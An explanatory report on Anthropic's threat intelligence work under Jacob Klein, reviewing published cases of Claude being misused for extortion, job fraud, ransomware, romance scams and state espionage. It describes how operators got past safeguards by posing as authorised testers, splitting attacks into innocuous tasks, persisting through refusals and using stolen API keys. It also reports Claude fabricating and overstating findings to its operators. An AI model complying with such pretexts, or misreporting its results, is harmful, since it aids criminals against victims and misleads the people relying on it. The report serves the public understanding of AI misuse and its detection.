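# Jacob Klein and Anthropic's threat intelligence reports on misuse of Claude

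## Jacob Klein's work and how Anthropic detects misuse of Claude

Jacob Klein is head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, the American company that develops and sells the AI model Claude. His team investigates people and groups who use Claude for hacking, fraud, espionage and other harm, and Anthropic has published some of these cases since March 2025. The reports matter because the team can read what an intruder asked the model to do while preparing and running an attack, while the victim's investigators usually have only the files and log entries the intruder left behind. Outsiders can rarely check the team's records, so much of what the public knows about criminal use of Claude depends on Anthropic's own account.

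Klein worked on the abuse of online platforms before he worked on AI. According to his biography at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, he was a strategic threat intelligence manager at Google during the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic, and designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. He then built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2026 the biography still listed him as head of threat intelligence at Anthropic. "My job is to find bad actors and understand what they're doing," he told a SANS summit in April 2026, in a talk covered in SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats, agentic attacks* (2026). His team also tries to get around Anthropic's own safeguards, according to RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Jacob Klein*.

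Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Klein wrote the August 2025 report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), with Alex Moix and Ken Lebedev. It covers ten cases, from extortion to romance scams. The November 2025 report covers one espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published on 3 June 2026, is a statistical study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The September 2026 report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking and biological misuse.

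### Terms used in the reports

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts malicious activity. Anthropic gives many of the threat actors it sees misusing AI a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. The group behind the espionage campaign is GTG-1002.

Many of the cases depend on agentic AI, which uses tools to carry out a long series of actions rather than just answering questions like a chatbot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write and run commands on a computer, so an intruder can have it do work that a hacker would otherwise do by hand. Security researchers use the term "vibe hacking" for directing an AI agent through an intrusion in ordinary language, perhaps without knowing the commands. More elaborate operations add scaffolding, the code and tools an operator builds around a model so that it can chain many steps together. Some scaffolding uses the Model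 Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools. Anthropic judges uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it, by the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

The team describes what happens inside an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues at different stages, and hundreds of specific techniques for achieving them. Lateral movement, for instance, is the tactic of moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

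### From a first lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* is the team's public account of how it works. A case begins with a lead from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce Anthropic's rules, intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators review the activity to work out what the actor was doing, how, and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it. They ban the accounts and use what they have learned to inform Anthropic's policies, product safeguards and classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block harmful requests and outputs. They also share some of their findings with governments, partners and the public.

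The ban is probably the least durable of these steps. In 2026 Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but it says the traffic quickly moved to another pool of accounts. Preventing further misuse therefore depends a good deal on strengthening defences. After an extortion case in 2025 (GTG-2002), according to Anthropic, the team began to build a classifier for that kind of activity, along with a new detection method. After banning a ransomware seller, it added ways of spotting malware that users upload, modify or generate.

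### The layers of defence

Klein and Moix described Anthropic's defences in its August 2025 video *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime*. Anthropic first trains Claude to refuse requests for help with crime. It then uses classifiers to catch what the training misses, and offline rules to check the text of prompts for signs of malice outside the live exchange. It also checks accounts at sign-up for features that suggest a known abuser. Finally, Anthropic exchanges information with governments and other technology companies. It shares indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack, such as IP addresses and email addresses, so that other platforms can find and remove the same people.

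The team does not expect the training or the classifiers to be perfect. In its own cases, the extortionist got past both while posing as an authorised security tester, and the ransomware seller kept trying after many refusals until Claude wrote the code.

A deeper limitation of checking what users ask is that most of a fraudster's requests can be ordinary, as in the North Korean job fraud. In that scheme, workers with false identities hold remote technology jobs and send their pay home to a government under sanctions. Klein and Moix estimated that about 10% of the workers' activity on Claude looked suspicious, mainly fake résumés and interview answers. The rest was ordinary coding help and questions such as how a muffin differs from a cupcake, which no classifier could sensibly block. The team had to rely on where the accounts connected from, and much of its knowledge of that infrastructure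 came from other investigators in government and industry.

### How Anthropic found its cases

The August 2025 report discloses more than usual about which of these methods caught which actors. Its clearest example of successful automated detection is the North Korean campaign known as Contagious Interview, in which hackers lure software developers with fake job offers and infect their machines. On 22 October 2024 the group created four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Anthropic presents this as proof that proactive measures work, and they did work on those accounts. But the hackers had used addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already exposed, so the system was detecting a group that was already known. The ban also did not stop the campaign, which went on to compromise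 more than 140 victims by outside researchers' count.

A Russian-speaking malware developer got further. The developer understood Windows internals well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code, working through the Claude website, the programming interface and Claude Code. Anthropic found the activity with Clio, its automated, privacy-preserving tool for analysing how people use Claude. By then the malware was probably in circulation. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, within two hours of Claude generating the code, in submissions from Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

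The longest case in the report is a Chinese threat actor's campaign against Vietnam. For nine months, the actor used Claude as a technical adviser, programmer and analyst across 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. It appears to have compromised targets including major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Investigators found the actor through ad hoc threat hunting, and the report records no automated alert. Anthropic built detection for such activity afterwards. Investigators also found the extortionist behind GTG-2002 through ad hoc threat hunting. Anthropic learned of the romance scam service, which had more than 10,000 monthly users, from an independent researcher's tip.

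These cases suggest that other misuse may have gone undetected. The automatic detection depended on earlier public exposure, and two of the most damaging operations were found because a person happened to search in the right place. An actor with new infrastructure and innocuous-looking requests might escape both kinds of detection. The reports give no way to estimate how many have, since they cover only cases that the team found and chose to publish.

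Newer evidence suggests the gap is wider in one respect. Criminals now steal API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call Claude, and work under the customer's name. Because they never have to sign up, checks on new accounts don't catch them. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign in 2026 that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic can also now require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans those who fail.

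### Dual use and the speed of attacks

In the 2025 video, Klein and Moix explain why Anthropic does not have Claude refuse all discussion of hacking, although that could avoid some of this. Security is a dual-use field. Defenders and attackers ask for much the same things, because testing a system's defences means attacking it. In one of Moix's everyday examples, a web developer finds a strange file on a malfunctioning server and asks Claude what it is. Claude identifies it as malware and explains how to clean up, which it could not do under a blanket refusal.

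Klein and Moix also argued that the usual practice of having a person on duty review software alerts can no longer keep up. In the extortion case, they said, Claude Code could break into a network, find the weak points and take the data before a human had time to understand the alert. They proposed using "AI to protect against AI". The argument is strongest for the victim's network, where the theft takes place. Applied to Anthropic's own platform, it suggests blocking requests automatically. That runs into a problem the two had just described, because the software must distinguish attackers from defenders using requests that can be nearly identical.

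### Real-time blocking and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic took that course in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, which came with classifiers that scan each request for prohibited or high-risk security content before the model responds. The writer at AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked while researching a worm that targeted Claude Code. By June, Guru and colleagues reported that the safeguards on the most capable models blocked activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft outright. Anthropic referred people doing riskier dual-use work to its Cyber Verification Program, where defenders can apply for fewer blocks.

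The program at first had a single level of access. On 6 October Anthropic split it into three tiers and incorporated Project Glasswing, a separate scheme through which organisations that secure critical software had access to Claude Mythos, a model with especially strong hacking abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), that its generally available models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". These were the tiers in early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

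| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

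Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent in every tier. Applicants must prove who they are, and Anthropic normally retains their data to watch for misuse. It plans to let eligible organisations keep that data in cloud storage they control, as part of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) described this system as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived API keys, which should make a stolen key less useful. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security blogger Helton compared the arrangement to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify a client's identity before opening an account.

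Security professionals have complained about wrongly blocked work since the spring. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that one suspect passage early in a conversation could cause Claude to reject harmless follow-up messages, forcing researchers to start again. In September, the safeguards interrupted IT blogger Sebastian van de Meer's Claude Code session, and a weaker model took over. Van de Meer (2026) explained in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers also check files, search results and whatever else the model reads, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. Anthropic warns that even approved members of the program may still have permitted work blocked. These individual experiences don't show how often the classifiers err.

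Tim Becker, quoted by PiunikaWeb, objected more fundamentally that real attackers run models on their own machines, so the blocks mostly hurt defenders. That is wrong as a general claim, since the September 2026 report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations. Still, strict safeguards do push some people elsewhere. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Mythos or on Fable, its most capable generally available model, which is consistent with the safeguards working but also with misuse going undetected. It also saw staff of the Chinese AI company Zhipu give up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and switch to an older Claude model and an American competitor's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

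Defenders can also switch models when safeguards block their work. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code in November 2026 to look for simple security holes in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on one's own systems, and in October Anthropic had said that any user could look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The developer did not say which Claude model he was using. He finished the job with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

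## Case reports on extortion, job fraud and ransomware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (March 2025) describes four operations and gives a baseline for later cases. In three of them, Claude did roughly the work of a programmer or a copy editor. A skilled developer used it to rewrite and extend tools for collecting leaked passwords, aimed at getting into internet-connected security cameras. Fraudsters posing as hiring managers used it to make their clumsy English read like a native speaker's, targeting job seekers in Eastern Europe. A novice went from writing simple scripts to producing tools for finding people's private information and a malware builder with a graphical interface. Anthropic could not confirm that any of the three had succeeded against a real victim.

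Claude made more of the decisions in the fourth case, an influence-for-hire business. The operator ran more than 100 fake accounts, each with a political persona, on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the accounts' replies and chose whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of a state campaign but did not confirm a link to any government.

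Four months later, Anthropic reported a case in which Claude was making decisions inside other people's networks.

### The extortion campaign

The threat actor in that case, GTG-2002, stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. This resembles ransomware, in which the criminal locks the victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Anthropic counted at least 17 such organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Klein said the campaign appeared to be the work of one hacker outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*.

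The operator first wrote Claude Code a guide with preferred attack methods, a way of ranking targets and the cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff reach an organisation's network from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. Klein and Moix explained that the operator would target an organisation in any industry, whether a church or a defence contractor, if it used a certain type of VPN for which the operator had passwords or hoped to guess them.

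Once inside a network, Claude Code looked for the most important machines, gathered more login details and helped the operator gain higher privileges and reach other machines. When security software caught one of its tools, Claude Code produced a version meant to escape detection. It copied out Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents subject to US arms export controls, then moved on to the next victim.

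Claude used each victim's stolen financial records to work out a suitable ransom and estimated what the data would fetch on the black market. It drew up "profit plans" with several ways of making money from the same theft: blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or threatening the individuals named in it. For the church, it picked out the donor records, reasoning that the church might pay to keep its donors' names and gifts private. The ransom notes, which appeared on the victim's machines at start-up, included the victim's financial figures, its number of employees, the regulations it might have broken, and a deadline of 48 to 72 hours.

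The operator chose the crime, supplied the methods, asked for the extortion scheme and nudged Claude along the way. Claude Code chose how to move through each network, which data to take and how to frame the threat. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might once have taken a team.

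"End-to-end" is a bit strong given the operator's guide and steering. Klein's comparison with a team is better supported, but he was comparing one sophisticated actor with a team of sophisticated actors. The detailed methods in the guide suggest that this operator knew how to break into a network. The case is therefore evidence that AI can replace a skilled criminal's colleagues, but much weaker evidence about whether a beginner could have done the same.

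Some of the figures are uncertain. Anthropic says in its report's summary that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000, while its detailed account gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The difference is small, but there is no way to tell which is right. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted over three months, which could be consistent with Anthropic's account if the 17 organisations are only those from the final month. Anthropic writes that the campaign "potentially" affected those organisations, so 17 is not a count of confirmed thefts or payments. Gizmodo calls the scheme the most profitable AI crime to date but acknowledges that it is not publicly known how much the hacker made or how many victims paid.

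Outsiders can check little of the report. Anthropic declined to name the victims, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) noted that the company published no technical indicators such as IP addresses or prompts. Anthropic's team wrote the report's ransom notes as simulations after studying files from the real operation. Anthropic did share technical indicators with authorities and partners, who are better placed to judge the report.

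The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, called the case "scary" and a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier. His informed opinion is that the story is plausible, but he was relying on Anthropic's own account. One of his readers, Matt, suspected that Anthropic was overselling its agent's role, because AI vendors like to show how powerful their products are. Anthropic does have that incentive, but it also has a reason not to exaggerate. Another reader, Miller, took the same story as a sign that Claude had very few guard rails, which a company would not want its customers to conclude.

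Later cases make the account more believable, though they also come from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company described thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. In one, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

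### North Korean remote workers

Outside evidence for the North Korean job fraud is much stronger, because other investigators were already following the scheme when Anthropic wrote about it, and they also found that the workers were using AI. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), which the identity-management company published four months before Anthropic's report, found that generative AI was integral to how the workers won jobs and held several at once. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts that were producing material for similar applications. It said that it could not determine the nationality or location of the people behind them, but that their behaviour was consistent with the North Korean schemes. Tom's Hardware reported that the security company CrowdStrike investigated over 320 cases of such fraudulent employment in 12 months and found the workers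 using AI code assistants and translation tools on the job.

Anthropic reports that 61% of the workers' activity on Claude was frontend development, which is work on the parts of a website or app that users see. Another 26% was general programming and scripting, 10% was interview preparation, and 3% was backend development, which covers servers and databases. About 80% of the use was consistent with holding a job. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts or conversations behind these percentages.

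Before being hired, the workers used Claude to invent careers and portfolios, tailor their résumés to particular job adverts and get through coding tests in real time. Once hired, they used it to do the job. Klein and Moix described workers pasting in a manager's whole project plan and asking how to start. Others needed help with emails, or with a colleague's remark about the first picnic of the season. Their employers often got useful work, and some of the workers counted as high performers, although several people may have been sharing one job.

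Anthropic concluded that the workers "do not appear to be able to write code", fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. In its web summary of the report, Anthropic (2025) added that North Korea used to train these workers for years, which limited how many it could send out, and that AI "has eliminated this constraint".

Chat logs can't support a conclusion that strong. They show what people ask for, and people often ask for help with things they could do themselves, especially when they hold several jobs. When Klein and Moix brought up the pasted project plans in the video, one of the speakers admitted to doing the same. Some of Anthropic's examples are stronger evidence, such as a question about how to check whether a programming language is installed, which a professional developer would not normally need to ask. But these examples are simulations too, and someone can know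 how to program without knowing a particular tool. The logs also overrepresent workers who depend on Claude, since those who code well without help leave few traces in them.

Watching the same people work without AI, for example in a supervised coding test, would give better evidence. Anthropic's bans might have provided a rough version of this. If the workers could not function without Claude, their output should have collapsed when they lost access, unless they moved to another model. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to them after the bans.

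Other accounts of the workers' abilities conflict. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, a joint investigation with IBM's X-Force security team, describes "thousands of skilled IT professionals", and Fortune also writes of thousands of men trained in information technology. But the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76, in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, cites the security company Expel's analysis of a North Korean group whose members could not write code without AI and who took about $12 million in three months. In a workforce this large, all of these accounts can be true. Most likely, Anthropic saw a group of weaker workers who relied heavily on AI and generalised from them to the whole scheme.

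Anthropic's web summary also overstates how much the company found for itself. The full report says these workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies "according to public reporting", but the summary includes this in what Anthropic "discovered". The scheme's revenue is also uncertain. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that it brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to Fortune, the FBI estimated between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, or an average of at most $200 million a year.

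38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) found that the North Korean workers at first got past online identity checks without deepfakes, and began using them more actively only in the third quarter of 2025.

### The ransomware seller

GTG-5004 was a UK-based actor who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it to other criminals on dark web forums from at least January 2025. The basic ransomware cost $400, a full kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a separate tool for hiding malicious programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The ransomware could encrypt files on a computer and on shared network drives, delete the backup copies that Windows keeps, and avoid common security products. The seller advertised the products as "for educational and research use only."

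Anthropic found the development work on its own platform and the forum adverts, which Klein and Moix said the team had traced back to that work. This is good evidence that someone built the ransomware with Claude and tried to sell it. Anthropic says in its web summary that the seller "sold" the packages to other cybercriminals, but the published evidence doesn't show a sale. Anthropic doesn't identify a buyer, a victim or an attack that used the ransomware. The evidence of possible use is firmer for the Russian-speaking developer's malware, which reached VirusTotal.

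Anthropic calls the ransomware capable based on its own technical analysis, but gives no results from testing it against security products. Matt, the sceptical reader of Schneier's blog, asked whether the malware worked at all, and objected to the "very bold claim" that the seller could not have built or repaired its core parts without Claude. Anthropic has somewhat more evidence here than in the North Korean case. It could watch the software grow from basic encryption to more advanced features as the seller prompted Claude, so it knows in some detail who wrote what. But the seller's use of Claude to write the encryption code doesn't show that they couldn't have written it themselves or copied it from somewhere else.

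Outside investigators could check the adverts because Anthropic published the address of the seller's site and an email address, unlike in the extortion case.

### Fraud services

The August report also has four short cases about the businesses that supply fraudsters. In the first, a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude, through the Model Context Protocol, to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited and ranked the victim's interests to build a profile for choosing whom to target. The member was showing this off to the forum, and Anthropic reports no resulting fraud.

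In the second case, a Spanish-speaking actor ran an invite-only shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards. The actor used Claude Code to help build a system that spread the checks over several services, kept going if one failed, and paced the requests to avoid attention. Anthropic does not give the number of cards.

Anthropic's entry on the third, a service selling synthetic identities, has only one sentence about the service because of an editing mistake. In that opening sentence, Anthropic states that an actor launched a working service with help from Claude. The rest of the entry repeats the text about the card shop word for word. Anthropic does not appear to have published a corrected version.

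The romance-scam bot is the best documented of the four. It ran on Telegram and offered several AI models. Its operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies, while other models produced the pictures. The researcher who tipped Anthropic off had already described the bot publicly. Frank on Fraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the channel had more than 81,000 members, and Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* later reported over 131,000. Anthropic's count of over 10,000 monthly users doesn't necessarily conflict with these figures, because people who join the channel may rarely use the bot.

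This case is unusual because anyone in the channel could read the scammers' requests. Frank on Fraud describes one exchange in which an elderly man wrote that his daughter wanted him to move to California and that he didn't want to get in her way. The scammer asked the bot for a reply and received one about the man's "deep fatherly love". Outsiders could therefore confirm that scammers were using AI on real victims, but not which model had written a particular reply. The researcher wrote only that the bot "claims to use" Claude and ChatGPT.

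It is harder to know how much the bot improved the scams. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, found that much of the practical experimentation with AI was in romance fraud and a related trade in simulated sexual chat. Both had relied on automation and faked video long before generative AI, and the newer attempts often still used packs of ready-made messages and pictures. One forum user complained that the AI was easy to spot if a customer asked it a complicated question. But the bot gives a scammer who speaks only Chinese a fluent reply to send to someone in Japan or the United States within seconds, which a pack of stock messages can't do.

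### How far a case report can go

A well-documented case proves that something is possible, even if other attempts fail. If GTG-2002 went as Anthropic describes, then by the summer of 2025 a coding agent could carry out most of an extortion campaign against real organisations.

The case reports don't show how common such campaigns are. Anthropic has described its choice of cases in different ways. In March 2025, it called them "representative of broader patterns" in its monitoring. In the August video, Klein called sophisticated misuse "very rare", and in September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. These statements can be consistent, because a rare case may be an extreme example of a common pattern. But calculating a rate requires the number of accounts that Anthropic examined and the number it missed, and the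 case reports include neither. The August report suggests that the same patterns probably hold for all leading AI models. That is reasonable, and OpenAI's job-fraud case supports it, but Anthropic's own records can't establish it.

The other gap is what would have happened without AI, which is needed to measure uplift. In any one case, only the harm done with AI can be observed. Without Claude, the ransomware seller might have given up, or might have bought someone else's code and resold it. The North Korean scheme offers the best chance of a comparison because it was running well before these models existed. But the comparison would require yearly figures for the number of workers and their earnings, and the FBI estimate that Fortune cites is a single total for five years.

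## The 2025 espionage campaign, the dispute over it and the response of governments

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which, by the company's account, Claude did most of the hacking. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

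Anthropic called this a significant escalation from GTG-2002's extortion campaign, in which it said humans had remained "very much in the loop". Klein had earlier described Claude as running that campaign "end-to-end". This change in description is a good reason to look closely at what Anthropic means when it calls an attack autonomous.

### The six phases

The operators built what Anthropic calls a framework around Claude Code. It ran several copies of Claude at once, kept track of what they found and moved the attack from one phase to the next. To get around Claude's training, the operators posed as security testers and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude worked more independently as the attack went on, but people still had to approve certain steps.

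| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Very little | Picked the organisation and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time | Reviewed the findings |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the break-in |
| 4. Lateral movement | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
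| 5. Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the whole attack | Used the records to plan what came next |

In one of the successful intrusions, Claude mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. At a technology company, it searched the databases and picked out proprietary information. Claude's records let the operators stop work and resume it days later. Anthropic also found signs that the operators passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

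In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country. They gave the group the maximum risk score, 100, and called it the highest-risk actor they had seen. Anthropic devised the scale and scored its own case, so the score adds little to the evidence. The group used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors in the same study, and several low-risk actors used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because it had Claude chain the techniques together and decide what to do next.

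### What the 80–90% figure measures

In the full report, Anthropic estimates that Claude independently carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of an attack rather than choosing targets and approving decisions. Most coverage of the campaign repeated this figure. In the web summary of the same title, Anthropic gives it as 80–90% "of the campaign", which is a broader claim. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't show the calculation.

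The full report includes two worked examples with times. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability and breaking in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing. Depending on how these times are paired, the human share of the total ranges from about 1% (two minutes against four hours) to 14% (ten minutes against one hour). If short runs went with short reviews and long runs with long ones, the share was about 3% to 5%, well under the 10 to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic assigns to people. Anthropic's estimate is therefore probably based on a count of tasks, or includes human work that the examples leave out.

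The examples and the percentage for tactical work leave out the building of the framework, which people did. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said, "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework."

Anthropic doesn't say how long the attackers took to build the framework. If Claude had spent the full four hours of the first example on each of the 30 targets, and another six hours extracting data from five of them, it would have worked for 150 hours, about as long as one developer works in a month. This rough calculation omits some of Claude's work, such as moving through the networks, but a small team could easily have spent more hours on the framework than Claude spent on the attacks.

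Counting hours also understates Claude's contribution, because Claude worked much faster than a person. Klein thought the same job would have taken a team of about ten. This is perhaps the most useful of Anthropic's estimates, because it compares the campaign with what people would have needed without AI. If one operator did the work of ten, the campaign saved 90% of the labor, which is the top of Anthropic's range. The group could also reuse the framework, so the average effort per target fell with each new target.

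Klein still called this the most autonomous misuse his team had seen, though he said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". For instance, after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not begin penetration testing until a person had reviewed the list. According to Anthropic's web summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

### False findings and a corrected number

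The reviews mattered because Claude's reports to its operators were unreliable. It claimed to have obtained logins, but they didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It is unclear how often Claude reported false findings. According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The web summary says only "occasionally", and an Anthropic witness later told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated". Anthropic gives no error rate in any of these accounts. The false findings are also hard to reconcile with the short review times. The full report says the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully, but ten minutes is not long to check four hours of work by an agent that fabricates data. Perhaps the operators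 checked less than they should have, or the examples show runs that went well.

Anthropic corrected one error in its web summary, which originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, the day after publication, the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times slower. No human hacker could keep up with even the lower rate, and Anthropic argues in the full report that the tempo proves the AI was working autonomously. The tempo shows that software was issuing the requests, but an ordinary script can also send several per second, so speed alone can't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

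### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Security professionals first complained about what Anthropic had left out. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the group's techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant whom The Stack identified as Kostas T described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", in effect an advertisement for Claude.

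Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly. This helps those organisations, but a hospital or small manufacturer without an agreement gets no indicators to search its logs for, and outsiders still can't check Anthropic's account.

Anthropic agrees with Beaumont about the techniques, saying that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It takes this as a warning, because other groups can get the same tools. Beaumont's point is reassuring only if defenders act on what they already know, and many are slow to do so. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, later gave Congress figures from Verizon showing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers can begin exploiting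 known flaws en masse in a median of five days.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI", as opposed to what standard tools could have done. She also asked where the model had hallucinated and how often people had to step in. Anthropic's count of decision points and Klein's ten-person estimate partly answer these questions. But the estimate is a judgement, and Anthropic hasn't published the prompts, code samples or failures that Easterly thought defenders needed.

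A controlled test would give better evidence of how much the AI contributed. Researchers could run a similar framework against a practice network with and without a language model, then compare the time taken and the number of successful break-ins. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a comparable framework and a public version of ChatGPT. Their work makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it doesn't measure the AI's contribution to this campaign.

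### The attribution to China

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the network equipment company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model, whose maker was likely to catch them, when they had private models of their own. She suspected that they wanted to be seen, to show the US government that they could do what it feared.

Anthropic's simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job. The rest of its account also fits poorly with a publicity stunt. In that account, the group concealed where its traffic came from and apparently handed its access to other teams, neither of which a group seeking publicity would have needed to do.

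Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and it chose targets that China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. Its members worked mostly from nine to six "like a standard bureaucrat", took weekends off and were apparently inactive on a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

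The infrastructure is potentially the best of this evidence, because it could connect the group to specific earlier operations, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Working hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate an office day. The holiday is puzzling, because neither Klein nor the company's witness in Congress named it, and Anthropic's published timeline puts the campaign in September, before the National Day break starts on 1 October. The accounts may have been active for longer than the attacks, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

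Outside sources have not settled the dispute. MITRE lists the campaign in its ATT&CK catalogue and describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The entry isn't independent confirmation, because it credits every technique to Anthropic. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a China-aligned actor whose AI agent scanned a network, collected logins and moved between machines on its own. This makes the method more believable but doesn't confirm anything about GTG-1002. By early December 2026, it appeared that no victim had come forward and no outside investigator had published evidence for or against Anthropic's account.

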